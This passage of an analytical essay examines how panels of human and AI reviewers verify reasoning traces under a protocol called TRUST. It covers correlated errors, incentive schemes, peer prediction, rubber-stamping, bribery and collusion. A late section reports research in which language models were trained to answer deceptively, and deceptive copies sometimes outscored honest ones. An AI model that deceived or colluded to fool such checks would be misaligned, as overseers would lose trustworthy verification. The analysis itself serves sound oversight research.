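TRUST's repair loop would also let more sound traces through. This estimate assumes that rewriting a step doesn't change whether it is sound, and that each round brings new, independent votes. A sound step's chance of passing would then rise from 39% in one round to 92% within five, but an unsound step's would rise from 6.6% to 29%.

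### Why a share of approved steps is not enough

TRUST's weighted threshold of 55–75% avoids the all-steps problem, but it can pass a trace with a fatal error. If a trace has 20 equally weighted steps and only the last inference is fatally wrong, perfect reviewers would approve 19 steps and fail the last, and the trace would pass with 95%. TRUST also fails segments that depend on a failed one, but that would not help because nothing depends on the last step. More or better reviewers would not change the result, because every vote was already right.

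A single bad step can make a whole trace incorrect. If a trace has S equally weighted steps and passes when the share of approved steps meets a threshold, that threshold must be above 1 − 1/S to reject a trace with one bad step, which means every step must pass. At a threshold of 55%, a 20-step trace could pass with nine independent errors. The share of approved steps may still be a reasonable score for comparing models, since a trace with one bad step is usually better than a trace with nine.

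TRUST's stricter rule requires every segment on the critical path from goal to answer to pass. This closes the loophole if the path includes every step the answer depends on, but the segments' chances of passing then multiply, as in the ten-step calculation. In the 2025 *TRUST*, the sample graph for the tunnel problem has a critical path of nine segments, of which one goes to people, one to a language model and seven to programs. If five people and five models vote on their respective segments and each segment needs four correct votes, a sound trace passes with probability 0.39 × 0.98, or about 38%. The human panel's 0.39 chance of passing a sound segment is enough by itself to make the rule reject most sound traces.

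Voting step by step can also produce a verdict that most reviewers would reject. Suppose five reviewers read a trace with three steps. Three of them each object to a single, different step, and the other two find nothing wrong. Each step passes by four votes to one, yet three of the five reviewers think the trace contains an error. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Which result is closer to the truth depends on why people dissent. If lone objections are mostly slips, the step votes filter them out. If each objector has specialist knowledge of one step, the trace has three errors and the reviewers who caught them are all outvoted. When different panels judge different steps, as in TRUST, nobody can notice the conflict.

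### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that reviewers err independently, which TRUST's secret voting doesn't guarantee. Even if voters never communicate, their votes can be correlated because of common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or conditions like noise and heat (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). The correlation is usually positive, so one reviewer's mistake makes it more likely that the others are mistaken too.

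Reviewers of a trace share a lot, including the text they read. Suppose the software that divides the stroke trace shows reviewers only "below 75, so no points" and omits that the number below 75 is the patient's creatinine. The patient is 58, which is also below 75, so every competent reviewer will pass the step, as would a hundred more given the same extract.

Dietrich and List (2002) analyse this situation in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror receives a separate signal about the truth, whereas in theirs the truth produces one body of evidence that all the jurors interpret. They imagine an ideal observer who reads the evidence as well as possible but may still be misled, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. They assume that each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing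 with the ideal observer and that, once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' votes are independent. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy that no number of jurors can raise. According to Dietrich and List, most earlier models of dependent voters had found a milder effect, in which a large jury still approaches certainty, but more slowly, if the correlations are not too high. Models by Grofman, Owen and Feld, Nitzan and Paroush, Boland, and Estlund dealt with jurors who follow opinion leaders, and Ladha studied how free speech keeps correlations low. In the published version of their paper, Dietrich and List (2004) conclude that if a court's standard for "beyond reasonable doubt" is high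 enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to meet it. Likewise, if 6% of unsound steps look sound to an ideal reader of the extract, no panel that sees only the extract can honestly certify a false acceptance rate of 1%.

Suppose, for example, that on a fifth of all steps every reviewer reaches the same verdict, and that verdict is wrong 30% of the time. On the other steps, their errors are independent. However many people vote, the error rate per step can't fall below 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is then at least 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Using 130 reviewers per step, which was supposed to reduce that chance to 1%, would barely improve on a panel a third of the size.

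Weaker correlation also reduces the benefit of a large panel. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes in a panel of 131 varies from step to step as much as it would in a panel of about nine independent reviewers. By this measure, no panel could do better than ten independent reviewers.

Shared difficulty is another form of dependence. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time overall may be right on 80% of ordinary steps and only 30% of deceptive ones. If a fifth of the steps are deceptive, the average is still 70%. The majority now gets better on the ordinary steps as the panel grows but worse on the deceptive ones. A lone reviewer has a 30% chance of judging a deceptive step correctly, while a panel of 21 has less than a 3% chance. The table compares the majority's accuracy in three cases where each reviewer is right 70% of the time on average:

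| Reviewers | All errors independent | Same verdict on a fifth of steps | A fifth of steps deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% | 79% |
| 21 | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at just under 81% with 13 reviewers and then falls back towards 80%. An operator who knew only the average error rate could not tell which column applied.

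*Jury Theorems* explains why treating each kind of step separately rarely repairs the theorem, even though votes may be independent once the circumstances are fixed. Independence is plausible only if the description of the circumstances includes everything that could mislead several voters at once. Some descriptions that detailed will pick out cases in which most people are wrong, which violates the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than not. The entry concludes that it is reasonable to expect larger groups to do better under suitable conditions, but untenable to expect huge groups to be infallible. Certifying a long trace requires error rates close to zero on every step, so it depends on the part of Condorcet's result that the entry rejects.

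To allow for correlated errors, Huang and colleagues suggest adding correlation parameters to the formula for a segment's pass probability and using inequalities designed for weakly dependent votes. They don't carry out either calculation, so all the white paper's figures belong in the first column of the table.

### Estimating error rates from the votes

An operator who wants to use any of these formulas needs to know how often the reviewers are wrong. Gold questions can provide an estimate, but good ones are expensive to write. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that needs no answer key, only a set of items on which several people have voted. It estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). Applied to reasoning steps, it works as follows:

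1. Start with a guess about which steps are sound, such as the majority verdicts.
2. Treat the guess as true, and calculate how often each reviewer passes sound steps and how often each passes unsound ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is sound, giving more weight to reviewers whose votes distinguish well between the two kinds.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

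How votes are weighted can make a large difference. Suppose an expert reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, four others are wrong 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. A simple majority is right only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the expert alone. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is 2.9 for the expert and 0.4 for each of the others. The expert then outvotes the other four combined, and accuracy returns to 95%. TRUST weights votes by stake, which would help here only if the expert also had the largest stake.

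*Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) describes the full Dawid-Skene model, which gives each worker separate accuracies for positive and negative items. A rubber-stamper is right about every sound step and wrong about every unsound one. If 80% of steps are sound, this person's overall accuracy is 80%, which looks better than that of the honest expert in TRUST. With separate rates, the rubber-stamper's approval gets zero weight because it carries no information. In the paper's simulations of a simpler version of the model, with one accuracy per worker, weights estimated from the votes did nearly as well as weights based on the true error rates.

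The Dawid-Skene method can work even when most of the crowd is useless. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most workers are spammers and majority voting stays unreliable however many people vote, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate shrinks exponentially. But the result depends on the starting guess. If EM starts from the majority verdict and five of nine reviewers approve everything, every step is marked "sound" and EM has no unsound steps to learn from. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a 2014 remedy by Zhang and colleagues, who estimate the starting error rates from statistical patterns in the votes (the method of moments). It also lists Whitehill, Raykar, Welinder and Liu among the many others who have built on EM. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) offers a faster variant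 with similar accuracy, and notes that many researchers still use the original as their baseline.

There is also a formula for the number of workers the model requires. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, show that to bring the error rate down to ε, the number of workers m must satisfy:

m > (1/I) × log(1/ε)

I is the average Chernoff information, which measures how well a worker's vote separates the two possible answers. If every reviewer is right with probability p on sound and unsound steps alike, I = −log(2√(p(1 − p))). For p = 0.63 it is 0.035, and an error rate of 0.001 requires about 200 reviewers. This is more than the earlier estimate of 130 because the formula keeps only the exponential part of the error and drops a factor that helps smaller panels. By either estimate, each reviewer who is only slightly better than chance contributes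 very little.

Dawid-Skene estimation infers reviewers' error rates from their ordinary work, but a certificate based on those rates would depend on the standard model's assumption that reviewers' votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose eight of nine reviewers learned the same false rule and the ninth knows it is false. Whenever the rule comes up, the eight agree, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that they are right. It then lowers the ninth reviewer's estimated accuracy and gives their vote less weight on other steps. The estimated error rate will be low because so many reviewers share the mistake. The operator needs an outside check to discover this, such as gold questions that test the false rule.

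### How many approved traces are flawed

Even with exact error rates, a buyer needs the base rate to work out how many approved traces are flawed. Let b be the base rate for whole traces, s the chance that the crowd accepts a sound trace, and f the chance that it accepts a flawed one. The flawed share of accepted traces is:

(1 − b)f / [bs + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a crowd accepts 95% of sound traces and 20% of flawed ones. If 80 out of 100 traces are sound, it accepts 76 of them and 4 of the 20 flawed ones, so 5% of accepted traces are flawed. If only half are sound, a crowd with the same error rates accepts 47.5 sound traces and 10 flawed ones per 100, so about 17% of accepted traces are flawed. To get the flawed share down to 1%, the crowd would have to reduce false acceptance from 20% to about 3.8% in the first case and to just under 1% in the second.

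The share of whole traces that are sound can be much lower than the share of sound steps. If 70–85% of segments are sound, as in *TRUST*, and errors are independent, a ten-segment trace has a 3% to 20% chance of containing no errors. Even at 20%, about 46% of the traces accepted by the same crowd would contain an error. More traces are probably clean than this calculation implies, because errors tend to cluster, with one wrong step often leading to others. Some errors also don't affect the conclusion. But an operator who uses the share of sound steps as the share of sound traces will greatly overstate how likely an approved trace is to be free of errors.

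If half the traces are sound, requiring a second, independent panel to accept each trace as well would cut the flawed share of accepted traces from 17% to about 4%. If the second panel accepts the same flawed traces as the first, the share stays at about 17%, even though the buyer has paid for both panels.

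## Theory of paying for honest checking when the truth is unknown

Two panels will accept the same flawed traces if neither reads the steps. A payment rule should make reading worthwhile, but TRUST's payoffs make it more profitable not to read.

### Approving everything under TRUST

In TRUST's main example, a reviewer with the worst reputation earns 6 for agreeing with consensus and loses 4 on average for disagreeing. Suppose 85% of steps are sound and consensus always matches the truth. Someone who approves every step unread then earns, per step:

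0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 4 = 4.5

The honest reviewer with a 30% error rate earns only 3.0. This reviewer and a rubber-stamper would earn the same if 70% of steps were sound, and the rubber-stamper would earn more if the share were higher. Huang and colleagues consider 70% the bottom of the typical range.

The 2025 version of *TRUST* describes rubber-stamping as profitable until the reviewer's reputation falls critically low. But reputation is a running average of agreement with consensus, so it would settle around 0.85 for the rubber-stamper and 0.70 for the honest reviewer. The protocol would penalise the honest reviewer's disagreements slightly more often. If rubber-stampers hold two thirds of the stake on every panel, "pass" becomes the consensus on every step and they earn the full 6 each time. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes would earn only 4.5, because consensus would contradict them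 on every unsound step.

Huang and colleagues counter rubber-stamping with gold questions that contain planted errors of varied difficulty. Suppose these make up a share g of all items and are scored like the rest. The rubber-stamper is then right on 0.85 × (1 − g) of items, and the honest reviewer is still right on 70%. The two are equal when g = 1 − 0.7/0.85, or about 18%, so even before counting the cost of effort, more than one item in six would have to be a planted error. If careful reading costs the reviewer 1 unit per step, the share rises to 29%, and at 2 units it is 41%.

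Varying the difficulty of planted errors matters because a reviewer might skim for obvious mistakes and approve the rest. If a third of the planted errors are obvious and a skimmer catches only those, the operator again needs about 29%, even if reading takes no effort. Huang and colleagues' other check, which compares approval rates on easy and hard steps, would catch a reviewer who approves everything and doesn't know about the check. A reviewer who did know could evade it by rejecting a few difficult-looking steps at random.

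The operator could plant fewer errors if it raised the penalty for missing one. With a penalty of about 35 instead of 4, planting errors in 5% of items would be enough to cancel the rubber-stamper's advantage, again ignoring the effort of checking.

### Spot checks and the size of the penalty

This trade-off between frequent checks and large penalties is easiest to see with a flat fee. Suppose the operator pays the same fee for every verdict and, with probability p, compares the verdict with a trusted answer. A wrong verdict on a checked step costs the reviewer L. A careful verdict costs c in time and effort and is right with probability a, while a lazy one costs nothing and is right with probability a₀. Care pays if it reduces the expected penalty by at least the cost of the effort:

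p(a − a₀)L ≥ c, so L ≥ c / [p(a − a₀)]

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) derive the minimum checking probability from the same comparison. Above that minimum, honest effort is a reviewer's best choice whatever the other reviewers do, because their votes don't affect that reviewer's pay.

Suppose effort costs $2 per step, 85% of steps are sound, and the operator checks a random 5% of them. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time improves on blind approval by only 10 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $400. At 90% accuracy, it must be at least $800. For the human expert in TRUST, who is right 70% of the time, no penalty works, because blind approval is right more often than careful reading, and a larger penalty makes blind approval more attractive. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that someone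 who knew a check was coming would prefer to make the effort.

Planted errors are much more efficient than random checks because blind approval is always wrong on them. If 5% of items are planted errors and a careful reviewer catches 70% of them, a $57 penalty for approving one is enough to deter blind approval. The operator also needs some gold questions with sound reasoning, or reviewers could avoid the penalty by rejecting everything.

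Reviewers can't lose more than they have put at risk. With a $100 stake, the operator would need to check 20% of steps at random to motivate the reviewer who is right 95% of the time, or plant errors in about 3% of items to motivate one who catches 70% of planted errors. These figures assume that the whole stake is at risk on every step. Someone who approves 100 steps without reviewing them before the operator settles saves $200 of effort and can lose only $100. The operator therefore has to settle often, hold back wages, or ask for a stake that grows with the amount of work it hasn't yet checked.

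Honest mistakes add a second limit. A careful reviewer still loses p(1 − a)L on average, and will quit unless the fee covers that loss as well as the effort. With the smallest penalty that works, this means:

fee ≥ c(1 − a₀) / (a − a₀)

With random checks and effort costing $2, the fee must be at least $3 for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, $6 at 90% and $30 at 86%. This minimum does not depend on the probability of a check, so rare checks with large penalties cost the operator no more in fees than frequent checks with small ones, but they are harder on the reviewer. Even with planted errors in 5% of items and a $57 penalty, a careful reviewer who misses 30% of the planted errors has a 78% chance of paying at least one penalty in 100 steps.

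Another option is to let anyone check results. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), whoever submits a result posts a bond and loses it if someone successfully challenges the result. The expected loss from a wrong result is the chance of a successful challenge times the bond, so a $100 bond and a 10% chance give an expected loss of $10. The analysis assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but not for a disputed inference, because re-running the reasoning cannot settle whether the inference is valid.

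### Paying for what a verdict predicts

Trusted answers are expensive, and for some hard problems nobody has one. Peer prediction works without them by scoring each reviewer's report against other people's reports.

Paying reviewers for simple agreement doesn't work well. Suppose 85% of steps are sound and two reviewers, whose errors are independent, are each right 70% of the time. If one reviewer thinks a step contains an error, the step still has only a 29% chance of being unsound, because most steps are sound and reviewers often see errors that aren't there. The other reviewer has a 58% chance of passing it, so a reviewer who wants to agree should report "pass". TRUST's reward for matching consensus has the same weakness.

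Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 by having the operator convert each verdict into a forecast of another reviewer's verdict. In this example, "pass" becomes a 67% forecast that the other reviewer will pass the step, and "fail" becomes a 58% forecast that they will pass it. The operator then pays according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average from the forecast they believe. The reviewer who found an error believes the 58% forecast, so they report "fail" even though they expect the other reviewer to disagree.

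According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first mechanism to make honesty a strict equilibrium without verification. In such an equilibrium, anyone who changes strategy while the others keep theirs does worse. But the operator must know the base rate and the reviewers' accuracy to calculate the forecasts.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets this information from the participants. Each person gives a verdict and predicts how the others will vote, and a verdict earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. If people predicted on average that 15% would fail a step and 30% did, "fail" earns the bonus even though most people passed the step. This is attractive for reviewing traces, where a few people may notice what most miss. However, the original version guarantees the honest equilibrium only with infinitely many participants,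 as Gao and colleagues point out. Later versions work with small groups but still ask people for probabilities, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes as cumbersome and error-prone.

These rules also have dishonest equilibria. If everyone else approves everything, a reviewer's best response is to do the same. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings for two people who each give one of two verdicts on a single task. They report that any rule that uses only those verdicts and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that reveals nothing and pays more than honesty does.

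### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way around this in 2013 by scoring reviewers on several tasks at once. For two reviewers of reasoning steps, the rule works as follows:

1. Both reviewers judge several steps, including at least one in common.
2. The operator randomly picks a step that both judged, called the bonus task, and a different step from each reviewer, called the penalty tasks.
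3. Each reviewer gains 1 point if their verdicts on the bonus task match.
4. Each loses 1 point if the first reviewer's verdict on one penalty task matches the second reviewer's verdict on the other.

The reviewers don't know which steps are used for which part of the scoring. The last stage measures how often their verdicts match on unrelated steps, which is how often they would agree by habit alone. Two people who approve everything always net zero, because the last stage takes away the point they gained for agreeing.

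Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on a step when both are right (81%) or both wrong (1%), for a total of 82%. If 85% of steps are sound, each of them approves 78% of all steps. Their verdicts on unrelated steps therefore match with probability 0.78² + 0.22², or about 66%, and the average score is the difference, 0.16. The table compares three pairs of reviewers:

| Both reviewers | Agree on the same step | Agree on unrelated steps | Average score |
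|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Are right 90% of the time | 82% | 66% | 0.16 |
| Are right 70% of the time | 58% | 54% | 0.04 |

If a share b of steps is sound and each of the two reviewers is right with probability a, the average score is 2b(1 − b)(2a − 1)². Under this scoring, honest work earns more than rubber-stamping at any accuracy above one half. Neither TRUST's payoffs nor random spot checks could achieve this.

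Because the scores are small, the operator would have to pay about $12 per point to the more accurate pair and $49 per point to the less accurate pair to cover $2 of effort. The less accurate pair would also score −1 on nearly a quarter of bonus tasks, and each time an honest reviewer would owe $49 after doing $2 of work. The operator could add a fixed fee to prevent this, but rubber-stampers would collect the fee too.

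The theory allows such swings because it assumes that people care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) aims for the stronger guarantee that an honest reviewer is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, including people who dislike risk.

Subtracting chance agreement needs some adjustment when checkers can give more than two verdicts. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of essays graded from one to five. If two graders both report a one whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two, they can agree more often than if they reported honestly. In data from 17 online courses, the condition that rules out this kind of strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

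Their solution, called correlated agreement, counts two verdicts as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For verdicts i and j, the test is whether this difference is positive:

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies then earns more on average than honesty, and that anyone who ignores the work scores zero on average. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the operator must know which pairs of verdicts are positively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues also offer a version that estimates this from reports on many tasks. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a variant that doesn't need this knowledge, for settings where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

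Correlated agreement can also fail to reward reviewers for telling a minor slip from a fatal error, a distinction that matters for reasoning traces. Suppose reviewers choose between "sound", "minor slip" and "fatal error", and honest reviewers often disagree about which of the last two applies. If both verdicts are correlated with the same verdicts from other reviewers, the rule pays the same for either, so a reviewer who calls a fatal error minor earns as much as one who describes it correctly.

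### Agreement on a cheap signal

All these guarantees assume that two reviewers can agree only on their careful judgement of the work. Gao and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic. Students grading each other's essays can see the length, formatting and grammar at a glance and coordinate on those instead.

The obvious shortcut in reviewing a reasoning trace is to check only whether the final answer looks right. Suppose it does for 80% of items, and two reviewers vote on that alone. Their votes always match on the same item and match 68% of the time on unrelated items, so the chance-corrected rule gives them a score of 0.32. That is twice the score of honest reviewers who are right 90% of the time, for almost no work. The rule would also pay them for passing the flawed stroke trace.

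Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule that pays only on the basis of reports and doesn't require the operator to know how people's judgements are distributed. For every such rule, there is a situation in which all the reviewers would be better off coordinating on a low-effort signal than being honest. The proof uses a low-effort signal with exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgement. The operator would receive the same mix of reports either way and pay the same amounts, but reviewers using the low-effort signal would save the effort of judging carefully.

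Shnayder and colleagues reply that honest work still pays best if careful judgements vary enough from task to task, and agree closely enough between reviewers, to outscore every alternative. This condition is hard to meet when most steps are sound. If 85% of steps are sound, even reviewers who never make a mistake average only 0.255. Reviewers would score higher by all reporting any shared signal that splits the steps more evenly than 85 to 15.

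An operator could hide the final answer so that reviewers can't coordinate on it. TRUST does something similar by showing each reviewer only a small part of the trace. But reviewers could still coordinate on the length of a step or how confident it sounds, and hiding the rest of the trace makes some errors harder to find.

Gao and colleagues recommend returning to trusted answers, such as a teaching assistant's grades for a random sample of essays. They compare paying for the unsampled work with a flat fee and with peer prediction. They prove that, under mild conditions, peer prediction needs more trusted answers than a flat fee, even though it uses extra information. The proof covers all the peer-prediction rules of this general kind that they know of. With a flat fee, the spot checks only have to motivate one person to make an effort. With peer prediction, they also have to outweigh what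 the group could earn by coordinating on the low-effort signal.

Suppose careful work costs a reviewer $2 per item and earns $40 more than guesswork on each item the operator checks. With a flat fee, checking 5% of items is enough to cover the cost of careful work. Now suppose the operator pays $12.25 per point of chance-corrected agreement on the unchecked items, and reviewers can coordinate on whether the final answer looks right. Honest checking then pays the group better than coordinating only if the operator checks at least 9% of items.

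Gao and colleagues say that a flat-fee system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class, while experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. They also describe a compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues, who arrange students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and each layer below is scored against the one above. If all the students know which layer they are in and the top layer has good reason to be honest, everyone below it does too.

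### Peer prediction for language models

Peer prediction has a newer use in scoring language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to full written answers of 300 to 1,000 words, most of which is reasoning. Two or more models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, then estimates how likely the second model's answer is, both with and without reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is:

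log Pr(second answer | first answer) − log Pr(second answer)

If the expert considers the second answer twice as likely after reading the first, the score is log 2. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what other informed models will write, including their mistakes.

In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a model of either 135 million or 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge of answer quality worked less well. In evaluation, peer prediction detected deception better as the size gap between the expert and the tested models grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest this happens because a weak expert can't work out the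 answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and misleading text harms its predictions more.

These scores don't certify individual answers. In tests that paired an honest model with a deceptive copy of itself, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was at most 0.19, though Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one variable can only be right or wrong. Across whole subject areas, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

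Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. It still worked with models from different families and when half the models were deceptive. But in another test, which used four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. This problem mostly disappeared with a much smaller expert. The theorems behind the method cover a single model that deceives on its own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

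### When errors are rare

As AI systems improve, a larger share of their steps will be sound, which makes it harder to pay people to look for errors. If the share of sound steps rises from 85% to 99%, the average chance-corrected score of reviewers who are right 90% of the time falls from 0.16 to 0.013. To cover $2 of effort, the operator would then have to pay about $158 per point instead of $12.

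A bounty also fails to motivate checking when errors are rare. If finding an error earns $100 and checking a step costs $2, checking pays only if the reviewer can find an error in at least 2% of steps. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) argues that for any fixed rewards, the expected bonus doesn't cover the cost of checking if errors are rare enough.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states what blockchain researchers call the verifier's dilemma as a theorem. A prover submits work, and one or more verifiers report "success" or "fail". If honest work always passes and checking it takes effort, no payment rule can produce a stable outcome in which the prover never cheats and the verifiers always check. If the prover never cheats, a verifier does better by reporting "success" without checking. Once the verifiers stop checking, the prover can profit by cheating.

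Such games can reach an equilibrium in which provers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check. With a $100 bounty and $2 checks, provers would cheat about 2% of the time, because checking would be unprofitable at any lower rate. A language model's mistakes aren't a response to verifiers' behavior, so the theorem doesn't predict its error rate. The argument about verifiers still applies, because it depends only on how rare the errors are.

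Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin network on 4 July 2015. Their system, Truebit, pays strangers to carry out computations and other strangers to check them. Paying checkers just for checking gives them no reason to check properly, and paying them for finding errors works only if they expect to find some. Truebit therefore pays for errors and makes sure there are some to find.

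Truebit occasionally instructs whoever is doing a computation to submit a wrong result. That person then earns money for the wrong result and would pay a penalty for the right one. A checker who reports the error wins a jackpot. If one task in a thousand contains a forced error and each check costs $2, the jackpot must be at least $2,000 for a lone checker to break even.

Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these prizes the "Achilles' heel" of the system. People will look for ways to win a jackpot without doing the checking, so forced errors must appear random, and whoever submits one must have a reason to keep it secret. When someone reports an error, Truebit settles the dispute by narrowing the computation to a piece small enough for the Ethereum blockchain to run.

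Planting errors in reasoning traces is difficult because someone has to write a false step that looks natural and be certain that it is false. If the planted errors have a recognisable style, reviewers can learn to look for that style and approve everything else. Catching planted errors shows only that reviewers can find errors of that kind. They may still miss errors that come from a misconception they share with the person who planted them.

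Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with planted items, which they call flags. The system sets the flag rate, so verifiers know there is something to find even if nobody cheats. Verifiers report whether an item is honest, dishonest or a particular flag, and the system pays them by comparing their reports, so no trusted party has to reveal the right answer afterwards. An honest verifier at least covers the cost of checking, and one who doesn't check can't expect to earn anything. However, these guarantees assume that the other verifiers are honest. The basic model also assumes that honest work always looks honest to anyone who checks it, whereas TRUST's human experts would reject 30% of sound steps. Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to other error patterns, but the operator has to know those patterns to set the payments.

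### Bribes and collusion

Rewards for agreement are especially vulnerable to bribery because a voter's pay depends on what the others do. Suppose someone wants a TRUST panel to pass a bad step. Each reviewer expects 6 for voting with consensus and −4 for voting against it. The briber promises each of them 11, payable only if they vote "pass" and "pass" loses. A reviewer's average payoffs are then:

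| | "Pass" wins | "Fail" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "pass" | 6 | −4 + 11 = 7 |
| Vote "fail" | −4 | 6 |

Voting "pass" is better in both cases. If everyone reasons this way, "pass" wins and the briber pays nothing. Blockchain developers call this a P + ε attack. The briber needs some way to see how people voted and enough money to make the promise believable. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it out automatically. TRUST keeps votes secret until the deadline but then publishes them, so the briber can check.

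An honest reviewer might refuse the bribe on principle, or because a bad verdict could damage the whole system and reduce the value of their stake, but the payoff rule includes neither reason. A right to appeal to a larger panel would make the bribe harder to finance, because the briber would have to make the same promise to more people. Spot checks against trusted answers help more directly, because a reviewer who expects one has something to lose even if everyone else takes the bribe.

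Reviewers who together control all the reports can also collude to submit whichever ones pay best. Under TRUST's rule, they can approve everything. Under the chance-corrected rule, they could pass even-numbered items and fail odd-numbered ones. They would then always agree on the same item but agree on unrelated items only half the time, which gives an average score of 0.5, about three times that of honest reviewers who are right 90% of the time.

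Random assignment makes it harder for a group to control a panel. If colluders hold 30% of the places in a large pool, they fill at least four of the five seats on about 3% of panels. That may be enough for a group that only wants easy money or is willing to wait for the right panel. One person can also open many accounts. Requiring a stake for each account makes this expensive but doesn't stop a wealthy person.

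Zhao and colleagues show how a payment rule can tolerate a few corrupt reviewers. Honesty should earn more than any alternative by a wide margin, and individual payments should be small so that a corrupt peer can't change anyone's pay by much. Suppose honesty earns at least $1 more on average than any alternative when the peer is honest, and no payment or penalty exceeds $10. Honesty then remains the best choice if the chance of meeting a corrupt peer is below about 5%. This protects honest reviewers from scattered attackers but doesn't help when most of a panel is colluding.

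Even frequent gold questions would not prevent all collusion. Five reviewers could take turns, with one judging each step and the other four copying the verdict. They would all do as well on the gold questions as whoever judged the step, and the group would save four fifths of the effort. The operator would see five matching votes and might credit the panel with the 84% accuracy of five independent reviewers, when its real accuracy was the 70% of a single reviewer.

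## Experiments on pay, penalties and attention

All of these payment rules assume that reviewers work out what each choice pays and act on it. In experiments, people respond to money less predictably than that, and on some tasks they hardly respond at all. Much of the evidence on pay comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the amounts at stake are usually a dollar or two.

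### When a bonus improves the work

Proofreading resembles reviewing a reasoning trace, since both involve checking a text for possible mistakes. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) put 20 spelling mistakes into articles of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find them. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. These workers found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. Workers guaranteed the extra dollar did equally well, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 for those with the conditional bonus. Each additional typo therefore cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

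The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice. In a follow-up experiment, a 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, while each extra dollar was associated with workers finding 1.4 more typos. Workers did about equally well whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos to earn the bonus, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some of them gave up.

Ho and colleagues use these results to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 payment schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their bonus was only 3 cents on top of a base of 30 cents. Another team varied the bonus from 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent and saw no difference. Even the smallest bonus may have been enough to get people's full effort, and the team had no group without a bonus for comparison.

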